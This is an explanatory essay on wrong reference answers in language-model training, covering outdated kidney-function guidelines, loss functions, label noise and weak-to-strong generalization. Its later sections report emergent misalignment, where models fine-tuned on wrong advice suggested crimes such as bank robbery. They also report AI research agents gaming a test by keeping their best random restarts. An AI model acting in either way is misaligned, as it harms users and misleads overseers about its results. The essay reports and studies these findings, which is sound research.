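Developers often use answer keys directly to reward language models during training. Many benchmarks include a training part written by the same people in the same format as the test part. Tülu 3, for example, was rewarded for matching the stored answers in the training parts of GSM8K and of MATH, another mathematics dataset. In programming, scripts can turn a project's history into tasks with tests, and the procedure that produced SWE-Bench Pro can produce thousands of training tasks. A model can then miss the reward for correct code because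 a test checks for a detail the task didn't state, or get it for unfinished code because the test is too lax.

It is less clear whether training sets have more or fewer errors than the audited benchmarks. Experts reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, yet 42% of the problems still contained errors. Few training sets are reviewed that carefully, so they could have even more errors. But auditors choose benchmarks that strong models still fail, and broken items are concentrated among those failures. Most training questions are also easier, so their reference answers are more likely to be correct. Northcutt and colleagues found fewer errors in simpler datasets and in those that people had curated more carefully.

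A reasonable guess is therefore that a few percent of references are wrong for short, easy questions with careful authors. For difficult mathematics and for tests taken from software projects, nothing in the audits suggests an error rate below 10%, and it could be several times higher. These estimates are extrapolations, because developers rarely publish audits of the answer keys they use as rewards. Developers may also discard problems that their model never solves, which would remove many wrong keys along with some of the hardest valid problems.

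### Where the errors come from

Haste and tiredness are the most familiar causes of error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the influences on preference labels, along with culture, expertise, instructions and interface design, and notes that an annotator's standards can drift over time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful. Some of the differences in scores may have been deliberate, since the prompts were similar but not identical, but the result still shows that a majority vote can depend on a few unreliable people.

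People also make mistakes because they lack the knowledge to judge an answer. The same textbook gives the example of annotators who prefer a fluent wrong answer, and recommends fact-checking or expert labels. Sometimes annotators don't know what the researchers want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which people picked the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would have given 25%. Individual differences in taste should have lowered both rates equally, so either the labellers had misunderstood the goal or the researchers shared tastes that the labellers did not.

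Ambiguous wording causes more errors, as in the FrontierMath problems with missing assumptions. In SWE-Bench Pro, many task descriptions began as messages between colleagues, who could settle unclear points in a long discussion. A model gets the description without that discussion, but the hidden tests may require what the colleagues agreed on.

Faulty scripts can do more damage than a tired annotator because their errors are systematic. Such errors can arise without a bug in the usual sense. Programmers wrote many of the tests in SWE-Bench Pro to confirm one particular change, and some check for details of that change, such as the exact name of a class. The tests worked well for their original purpose but became faulty references when an automated procedure reused them to judge other people's solutions. Northcutt and colleagues also concluded that the errors in their datasets were mainly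 systematic, with labellers confusing particular categories, for example by mistaking a tiger for a cheetah.

Other references are wrong because the format allows only one answer where several are valid. A photograph of two objects gets one label, and a preference pair gets one winner even if one user wants detail and another wants brevity. Some references start out correct and become wrong when the standard they were based on changes.

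## References that were right once: outdated standards and guidelines

Suppose that in 2019 three American doctors wrote reference answers about kidney disease. They used the recommended formula for estimating kidney function, calculated correctly and checked one another's work. Some of their answers now conflict with American guidelines because the recommended formula changed in 2021.

The usual safeguards against annotation errors don't catch an outdated guideline. The doctors would have agreed on nearly every answer, as would any others who followed the same guideline. More training would only have made them apply the old formula more consistently. An official guideline is like the shared field guide in the mushroom example, except that annotators' jobs require them to follow it.

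### The kidney formula before and after 2021

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the millilitres of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. GFR is about 120 in young adults and declines with age, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions About GFR Estimates*. A GFR that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly is cumbersome, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

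The standard equation from 2009 appears in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the US government's kidney research institute. For a man of age $a$ whose creatinine level $S$ is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is

$$\text{GFR}_{2009} = 141 \left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{a} \times 1.159 \text{ (if Black)}$$

The factor of 1.159 reflected studies in which Black participants had higher average creatinine than other participants with the same measured GFR. Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a single factor ignores the diversity within each group. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, refitted the equation to the same data without race. Two American kidney organisations recommended the result that September, as the National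 Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) announced. For the same man, the new equation, which NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults* sets out, is

$$\text{GFR}_{2021} = 142 \left(\frac{S}{0.9}\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{a}$$

Take a 60-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 1.4. The 2009 equation gives $141 \times 0.586 \times 0.656 \times 1.159 \approx 63$, and the 2021 equation gives $142 \times 0.588 \times 0.689 \approx 58$. If repeat tests agree and his urine shows no sign of kidney damage, the correct answer in 2019 was that he did not have chronic kidney disease. Under the new rule, he does. For some patients who are not Black, the diagnosis changes in the opposite direction:

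| Patient | Creatinine | 2009 equation | 2021 equation | Change in diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man, 60 | 1.4 | 63 | 58 | From healthy to chronic kidney disease |
| Non-Black man, 60 | 1.3 | 59 | 63 | From chronic kidney disease to healthy |

The change does more damage to a dataset that stores estimated GFRs than to one that stores diagnoses, because the new equation changed nearly every estimate but few diagnoses. For a 60-year-old Black man, the diagnosis changes only if his creatinine is between about 1.36 and 1.45. Inker and colleagues projected that the share of adults with an estimated GFR below 60 would rise from 6.5% to 8.6% among Black Americans and fall from 6.9% to 5.3% among other Americans. If a dataset's patients resembled the population, about 2% of its diagnoses would therefore differ under the new equation, all for patients near the threshold.

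### Is the new rule more accurate?

Inker and colleagues compared both equations with measured GFR in 4,050 people whose data they had not used to fit either one. The 2009 equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The 2021 equation underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The gap between the groups grew from 3.2 to 7.6. NIDDK acknowledges this increase in *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* but describes the added bias as small enough for routine decisions.

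We can apply these median errors to the two men in the table, although errors vary widely between individuals. The non-Black man's measured GFR would be about 59 whichever equation we start from, so his outdated diagnosis would be correct, even though current expert opinion counts it as an error. The Black man's measured GFR would be 59 if we start from the old estimate and 61 if we start from the new one, so we can't tell which diagnosis is right for him.

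The measurements also leave some doubt. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the 2009 equation was no longer biased for Black participants but underestimated GFR in the others, and the gap between the groups stayed the same.

One argument for the new equation is fairness, since a lower estimate could bring earlier treatment to Black Americans, who suffer disproportionately from kidney failure. Inker and colleagues warn that it could also lead to overdiagnosis. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, replies that the old equation already led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR. He also cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis, though Inker and colleagues' estimates imply a fall of about 3.2 million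 in that group.

The European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without the factor for Black patients, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes. That version would give the Black man in the example a GFR of 54. Some American hospitals had also dropped the factor before the new equation came out. Inker and colleagues found that dropping it underestimated GFR in Black participants by a median of 7.1, the largest error of the three approaches.

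### How often medical advice changes

A *medical reversal* occurs when a randomised trial shows that an established practice is no better than an older or simpler one. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched 3,017 trials in leading journals, most of them from 2003 to 2017, and found 396 reversals. That is 13% of all the trials and 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices.

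National guidelines once recommended thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who did not, and the stockings caused more skin problems and other harms. Before the trial, a careful annotator would have ranked an answer recommending the stockings above one that left them out.

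Researchers are more likely to test practices that someone already doubts, so the 24% does not mean that a quarter of medical advice is wrong. The rate also varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, or 4% of all the trials and 13% of those on established practices.

A new trial can also be misleading. Herrera-Perez and colleagues started with 415 apparent reversals and dropped 19 because systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from many studies, contradicted them. Such reviews had confirmed only 53% of the remaining 396. One of the listed reversals comes from a trial of regular mammograms for women in their forties. Breast cancer deaths were 17% lower among women who had them, but the uncertainty ranged from 34% lower to 4% higher. The trial neither proved nor ruled out a benefit, so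 a developer would have been hasty to rewrite every reference on mammograms because of it.

### Do language models repeat old advice?

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built a test from reviews by Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence and updates many of its reviews. They found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict, which could be "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", had changed on 512 of them. For example, the 2011 review of whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children called for better studies, and the 2019 review found a possible small benefit.

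A changed verdict does not always mean the old advice was wrong. For 237 of the 512 questions, the old verdict was "not enough information". The other 275, about 18% of the questions with repeated reviews, had a definite verdict that a later review changed.

Eight models, released between 2023 and January 2025, gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions. Choosing at random among three verdicts would give the outdated one 33% of the time. Vladika and colleagues also scored the models separately against the old and new verdicts. Six models matched the old verdicts better, by at most 4.8 points, while Llama 3.3 matched the new ones better by 7.4 points. These results show that the models had learned little about the questions, but they are weak evidence of a bias toward old answers.

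Two other findings point more clearly to outdated knowledge. Across the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year, although the models' training data ran into 2023. Vladika and colleagues also found that the models' explanations often referred to old reviews, some a decade old. But recent questions may be harder, and all eight models are now well behind the best ones.

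Code that was once correct can also become outdated. Developers of software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, often *deprecate* a function, meaning that they advise against using it and may later remove it. For example, programmers used to add rows to tables in pandas, a Python library, with a function called `append`, which version 2.0 removed in 2023. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) reports that every code model it covers sometimes suggested deprecated functions, and that the surrounding code influenced how often they did so.

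Outdated code is easier to detect than outdated medical advice, because a program that calls a function that has been removed crashes. But it crashes only when run with the new version of the library. If developers test a model's programs with an old version of pandas, code that uses `append` will still pass and earn the reward.

### Why old material outweighs new

After a standard changes, most documents on the subject may still use the old one for years. The 2009 equation for estimating kidney function was standard for 12 years before a new one replaced it in 2021. If people wrote about these estimates at a constant rate and switched immediately, $12/(12+2) \approx 86\%$ of the documents would still use the old equation two years after the change, and the new one would not catch up until 2033. It would catch up sooner if publishing grew, and later if some people kept using the old equation.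 *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* notes that the Global Burden of Disease study for 2021, a large international comparison of health data, used the 2009 equation as its reference and adjusted results from other equations to match.

Older findings have also had more time to spread. Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, the public text collection used to train the OLMo 2 model, for the titles of the Cochrane reviews. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often.

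After a standard changes, the most common answer in the pretraining data is the old one, so averaging doesn't help. A model that always gives its most probable answer may repeat the old one even if it has also learned the new rule. Trusted references can correct this, since developers choose them and can give recent ones more weight. If those references are outdated too, they reinforce the old answer.

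Developers can also give the model a current document when it answers. Vladika and colleagues improved results by adding the first hit from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to the prompt. But models sometimes answer from what they learned in training instead of from the document, and the first hit may itself be out of date.

### What dates, versions and expiry rules can do

If references are dated, developers can find the ones that a change may have affected. When the new kidney equation came out in September 2021, a developer could have searched for every kidney answer written before then. But developers can't tell from the date alone which equation an answer uses, because laboratories switched at different times. A European answer from 2023 may correctly use the 2009 equation.

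A reference answer is more useful if it names the version of the formula used. NIDDK asks laboratories to state which equation they used, partly because a patient whose estimated kidney function falls from 63 to 58 might seem to be getting worse when only the formula has changed. If the reference also stores the patient's age, sex and creatinine, a script can recalculate the answer, but if it stores only "no chronic kidney disease", someone has to go back to the original record. Without a version, two reviewers can disagree even though both calculated correctly, as happened with some answers in MedCalc-Bench, a test set of medical calculations.

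Developers can also name the version of the standard in the question. "What is this man's GFR under the 2009 equation?" has the same correct answer in any year. But most users will ask about their kidneys without naming an equation, so the model still has to learn which one to use.

An expiry rule sets a date after which a reference needs rechecking. Deleting expired references would be wasteful, because Cochrane's verdict stayed the same on two thirds of the questions it reviewed again. If a guideline changes the week after a check, the reference can stay outdated until it expires. If developers record which guideline each reference follows, they can recheck the reference whenever that guideline changes.

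These records can't show which standard is correct, and an old standard may stay in use for one purpose after experts have abandoned it for others. Tufts Medicine's *estimating equations* describes a kidney formula from 1976 as highly inaccurate and no longer recommended, but still often used to choose drug doses. When standards conflict, a written demonstration can explain the disagreement, which an answer key that accepts only one diagnosis can't do. For the 60-year-old Black man, the demonstration could give both estimates, name the equations and suggest a test for cystatin C, a second substance in the blood. NIDDK recommends combining the two substances when an estimate is close to a decision threshold. In Inker and colleagues' data, the combined equation without race had almost no bias for Black participants and overestimated GFR by 2.9 in others.

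## Likelihood training: what copying a wrong answer does to a model

Likelihood training changes a model most where the model assigns the lowest probability to the reference answer. This helps when the reference supplies information the model lacks, but does harm when the model was right and the reference is wrong, as with the stored answer of 9 in the balloon question.

### How hard one reference pushes

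If the model gives the reference answer a probability $p$, the SFT loss is $-\log p$, and its slope is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left(-\log p\right) = -\frac{1}{p}$$

The slope of the loss is about −1.1 at $p = 0.9$ and −100 at $p = 0.01$, so a tiny rise in the probability of the unlikely answer lowers the loss about 90 times as much as the same rise for the likely one.

But training can't change a probability directly. The model computes a score $z_k$ for every token it could write next, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

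$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

When a token's probability is close to 0 or 1, a change in its score barely moves it. The exact rate is $p(1-p)$, so the slope of the loss with respect to the reference token's score is

$$-\frac{1}{p} \times p(1-p) = -(1-p)$$

Training pushes the reference token up by the size of this slope, $1-p$. The push is 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, so softmax reduces the ratio between these two cases from 90 to about 10. Training pushes every other token down by that token's own probability.

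In a simplified version of the balloon question, the answer is a single token, and the model gives 90% to 6 and 5% to 9. If the stored answer is 6, training pushes 6 up by 0.10. If the stored answer is 9, training pushes 9 up by 0.95 and 6 down by 0.90. If the model is equally confident on 1,000 such questions and 100 of the references are wrong, then at the start of training the 100 wrong references supply a total upward push of 95, and the 900 right ones supply 90. The wrong references are 10% of the data but account for about half of the training signal. If the model had no information about the answers and gave each one 1%, the wrong references would account for only 10% of the signal.

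Training on a wrong answer pushes the model toward it. The push shrinks as the model learns, to 0.5 when the model gives that answer a 50% probability and to 0.05 at 95%, but by then the model has copied the mistake. Wrong answers affect new questions more when the errors follow a pattern, because the pushes from random errors largely cancel out.

In a written-out solution, some tokens push the model harder than others. When the stored solution adds Jake's 3 new balloons to his 6, the 9 is correct arithmetic and the model already gives it a high probability, so that token has little effect. The strongest push comes earlier, from the words that bring in the 3. The model is therefore more likely to learn to count everything a question mentions than to learn bad addition.

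A model may give a reference token low probability because it has no strong prediction or because it strongly predicts a different token. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases using entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is high in the first case and low in the second, which the paper calls a *confident conflict*. SFT did almost no damage to the model's abilities in other subjects when it left out the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy.

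The full method multiplies each token's loss by the model's entropy, scaled so that the weight is 1 when 20 tokens are equally likely. For the balloon question, the weight would be about 0.13 if the remaining 5% of probability were on one other number. In a test with the small model Qwen3-4B, ordinary SFT on mathematics lowered the average score on three general tests from 81.1 to 76.5, while the weighted version lowered it only to 80.1. Mathematics scores were almost the same, at 69.4 and 69.3.

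However, the training set consisted of 19,000 solutions with correct answers, written by a larger model, so these conflicts were not reference errors. Diao and colleagues illustrate a conflict with a hypothetical model that would say "ball" where the reference says "truncated icosahedron". SFT can evidently damage a model by overriding its confident choices even when the references are right, so a conflict is a reason to check a reference but not proof of an error.

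### Loss functions that discount unlikely answers

If the model is usually right, it may make sense to give less weight to references it finds improbable. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested this by replacing $-\log p$ with a family of losses

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary SFT loss. At $\alpha = 1$ it is $1-p$, which the paper calls the $-p$ loss because the constant doesn't affect training. The push on the reference token is now $p^{\alpha}(1-p)$, or $p(1-p)$ for the $-p$ loss. The paper also tests a simpler version that keeps $-\log p$ but skips every token with a probability below 0.2.

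| Probability of the reference token | Push with $-\log p$ | Push with $-p$ | Push with $-\log p$, skipping below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

With the $-p$ loss, a stored 9 in the balloon question produces a gradient about half as large as a stored 6 does, instead of 9.5 times as large.

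Whether the $-p$ loss helps depends on how much the model already knows. In mathematics, where models gave the training tokens an average probability of around 0.8 before training, it did much better than ordinary SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.0% on five mathematics tests after ordinary SFT and 32.8% with $-p$, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.5% and 10.6%. In medicine, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses did about equally well. Li and colleagues also tested puzzles about letters drawn with keyboard characters. The models had hardly seen such puzzles before, and the average token probability was about 0.01. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% of them after ordinary SFT and none with $-p$. At that probability, the gradient of the $-p$ loss is only a hundredth of the usual size, so the model barely learned from the data.

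In another test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Li and colleagues trained only on the 10% of tokens to which the model had assigned the highest probability. This worked better than ordinary SFT on all tokens, and most of the harm came from the least likely 10%. They say these tokens act mainly as noise for a strong model, but they did not check how many were part of actual mistakes. An unlikely token can also be part of an unusual phrase or a fact the model needs to learn.

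The last possibility is the main drawback. A model trained mostly on text about the 2009 kidney equation will assign a low probability to the 2021 equation, so with the $-p$ loss it would learn little from a correct reference that uses the newer one. The loss preserves a model's outdated knowledge as well as its correct knowledge. Li and colleagues warn that a model can be confident without being capable.

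*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that even ordinary SFT tends to have trouble correcting answers that a model gives with high confidence. The paper's test flags an item if the model strongly prefers an answer that differs from the reference, and counts the model's answer as wrong. The test would also flag the balloon question, where the model is right. The paper's remedy is to train the model on texts about the disputed points, retrieved from sources such as Wikipedia, which at least brings in evidence from outside the dataset.

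### What random and realistic errors cost in accuracy

To see how much accuracy wrong labels cost, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) took Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative and flipped a random share of the labels before training. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent on the review task:

| Model | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
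|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the correct label was still more common for every kind of review, so a model that averaged out the errors would have lost little accuracy. Llama 2 came fairly close to this, while Qwen2 ended up less accurate than its training labels. Llama 2 did slightly better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and on a reading test it scored 52 with 30% wrong answers and 74 with 40%, so chance probably had a large effect on single results. Unlike wrong answers, typing errors in the questions made little difference to most scores.

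Random flips probably understate the harm that human mistakes do. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which the language model BERT coped well with artificial errors but did much worse with realistic ones, which depended on the content of each item. It also cites a finding that networks learn the correct patterns first and memorise wrong labels later, which is a reason to stop training early. Stopping early helps less with systematic errors, because the network can learn those as patterns too.

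Some loss functions can make training less sensitive to errors in the training data. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) tested such losses on small models that learned to find names in text from labels written by language models. The losses worked best when they matched the kinds of mistakes the particular labelling model made, and measuring those mistakes required a small set of correct labels.

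### Harm beyond the subject of the training data

The damage from training on wrong answers can spread well beyond the kinds of question in the training set. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*.

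In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that bad advice has the same effect. In each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on correct answers didn't behave this way.

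Training on subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because the grader classed absurd or satirical replies as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of these replies.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Acting like a malicious character makes bad advice more likely, which lowers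 the training loss, but the character also does other bad things.

When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers, models became mildly misaligned once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only once 75% of the code was insecure. The feature became more active with only 5% bad data, before the models gave any misaligned answers.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o, using training sets of 6,000 examples of which 10% to 90% were wrong. Their finance models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions only when at least 75% of the training data was wrong:

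| Share of wrong finance advice | Harmful answers, obviously wrong advice | Harmful answers, subtly wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 50% or less | 0% | 0% |

Subtle errors did more harm at 90% but less at 75%, so neither kind of error was consistently worse. Coding models gave no harmful answers at any share. The health results would have allowed a direct comparison with Wang and colleagues, but they are identical to the finance results, presumably by mistake.

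Wrong data also had little effect on the models' competence until there was a lot of it. The share of poor or dangerous coding answers was 3% when 10% of the data was wrong, 10% when half was wrong and 49% when 90% was wrong. For GPT-4o without this training, it was 4%. These numbers don't fit the paper's abstract, which describes a dramatic loss of performance with 10–25% wrong data. The number of excellent answers did fall sharply, from 89 for the original GPT-4o to 16 for the finance model trained on 10% obviously wrong data. But Ouyang and colleagues did not train a model on entirely correct data, so the training itself, rather than the wrong data, may have caused that drop, for example by teaching a plainer style.

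### Does it matter whether the model knows better?

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether having strong evidence against a false answer changes how misaligned a model becomes when it is trained on that answer. They used questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, none with harmful content. For each question, a model wrote a wrong answer and then rewrote it three times to make it worse. The researchers sorted the results into five levels of wrongness and trained Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately, with no correct answers mixed in.

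In one mathematics problem, the correct answer is 108. The mildest wrong answer has correct working but ends with 110. The worst misreads 90% as 10%, doubles a number it should halve, and ends with 240. In a trivia example, the mildest wrong answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the worst has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

Before training a model on wrong answers, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured its disbelief in them by how much more probability it gave to the correct answer than to the wrong one. Stronger disbelief led to more misalignment after training. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level of disbelief to over 60% at the strongest. The trained models wrote wrong answers when answering freely, but still gave the correct answer a higher probability when it appeared in a list of options. Villegas-Suarez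 and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

The model disbelieves absurd answers more than mild slips, but absurd answers also read more like the work of someone trying to mislead people, which might be why the model becomes misaligned. A further experiment partly addressed this by building two datasets around the same false claim, for example that Britain voted to stay in the European Union in 2016. For one, the model writing the answers was told to answer incorrectly and never admit it. For the other, it was given a description of a world in which the claim was true. The researchers removed these prompts before training, so the trained models saw only questions and answers.

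The instructed falsehoods led to more misalignment than the coherent stories for 11 of 12 facts. Among the models trained on instructed falsehoods, misalignment rose with how strongly the model's internal activity still favoured the true fact (correlation 0.96). Differences in wording may also have contributed to the difference in misalignment, since a simple classifier that counted words could tell the two kinds of dataset apart. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset, so content filters would not have caught either kind.

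These results seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtle errors were slightly more harmful than obvious ones, but the subtle errors in the two studies were of different kinds. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote the subtly wrong advice on request and could probably have recognised it as wrong. The mildest errors in *Knowingly Wrong* include slips as small as 110 for 108, which a model has much less reason to reject.

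### From deliberate falsehoods to ordinary mistakes

The experiments on emergent misalignment described so far used deliberately wrong answers written by language models, and these usually made up a quarter or more of the data. Ordinary training sets contain honest mistakes, probably at much lower rates. Wang and colleagues ran a more realistic test with human-written material, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 functions with security flaws from real software projects.

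Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but they also produced a lot of incoherent text. When Wang and colleagues considered only models that stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Data with errors was at most slightly worse than comparable data without them, and the feature linked to malicious characters was hardly active. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers, both incoherence and misalignment fell, so the unfamiliar style of the human text seems to have done more damage than its mistakes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise cautions that apparent misalignment may be mixed up with *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses earlier abilities, including good behaviour, as it learns something new.

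One exception was a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which became more misaligned on human data while staying coherent. But that version already gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test prompts, and the training amplified the same few kinds of bad answer instead of creating new ones. Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data that is more clearly malicious.

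Honest mistakes may do less of this kind of harm because they don't suggest bad character. Someone who miscounts the days of a fair gives no sign of wanting to mislead, and most of their other answers are right. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from training data, uses a language model to rate datasets on several drivers of the effect, including whether the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional or like random noise.

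It therefore seems unlikely that a few per cent of ordinary errors would make a model malicious. There is better evidence that the model learns the errors themselves, especially when they follow a rule. The conclusion about malice is less secure when a dataset is mostly right but wrong throughout on one topic, because none of the three groups tested that combination. Wang and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers within a subject, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only wrong ones.

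Correct references could also pose a risk if the model disbelieves them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a model can't tell a true update that contradicts what it learned earlier from a false claim. If disbelief causes misalignment, training a model on a new medical guideline could cause it too, even though the guideline is right. This remains a conjecture because they tested only false claims about facts the model had already learned. Their experiments also used only one supervised fine-tuning method and two model families, Qwen and Gemma.

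### Students that outperform their teachers

In the 2023 experiments described earlier, Burns and colleagues showed that a student model, GPT-4, could outperform a much weaker teacher after training on the teacher's answers, an effect called *weak-to-strong generalization*. They improved on plain SFT by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these differ from the teacher's labels. With this term, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. Like the $-p$ loss, the term relies on the student's prior knowledge, so it helps only when the student is right and otherwise entrenches the mistake.

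*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory for why the student doesn't simply copy its teacher: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how large the student's gain can be in a simple kind of neural network. Under favourable conditions, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. Under other conditions, the student gains less or nothing. The teacher in this theory makes errors because its network is too small, so the result doesn't show how well a student would overcome a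 different kind of error, such as one a human expert makes by following an outdated guideline.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that, in practice, student models have usually performed worse than models trained on correct answers. It also reports that confidently wrong labels can disrupt learning entirely when the student is given questions unlike those it trained on.

Later work narrowed the gap on one test almost completely. In a project that the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents search for better training methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student one with 4 billion, and the task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

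$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after training on correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, partly from how strongly the student's predictions conflicted with that label. It then trained the student on the corrected labels and repeated the estimate.

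The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels, and use each score to check whether a method was working. A developer with faulty references would not have this help. Some agents also gamed the test, for example by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that scored best. The best method also worked on new datasets in mathematics and programming, though another worked only in mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The model's preferences between replies were too weak to show which labels needed correcting.

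## Preference training when the wrong answer is marked as better

A preference pair with its labels swapped trains the model to make the worse answer more likely relative to the better one. DPO, like SFT, updates the model most strongly where its predictions differ most from the data, but DPO measures that difference relative to the model at the start of DPO training. A mislabelled pair therefore has no more effect than a correct one at first, but its effect grows as the model learns from the correct pairs.

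### Turning rankings into probabilities

Most preference methods rely on a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, its reward. The chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

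where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better answer 73% of the votes, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%. The remaining 10% can reflect taste or hesitation, so some labels will favour the worse answer even if nobody clicks the wrong button.

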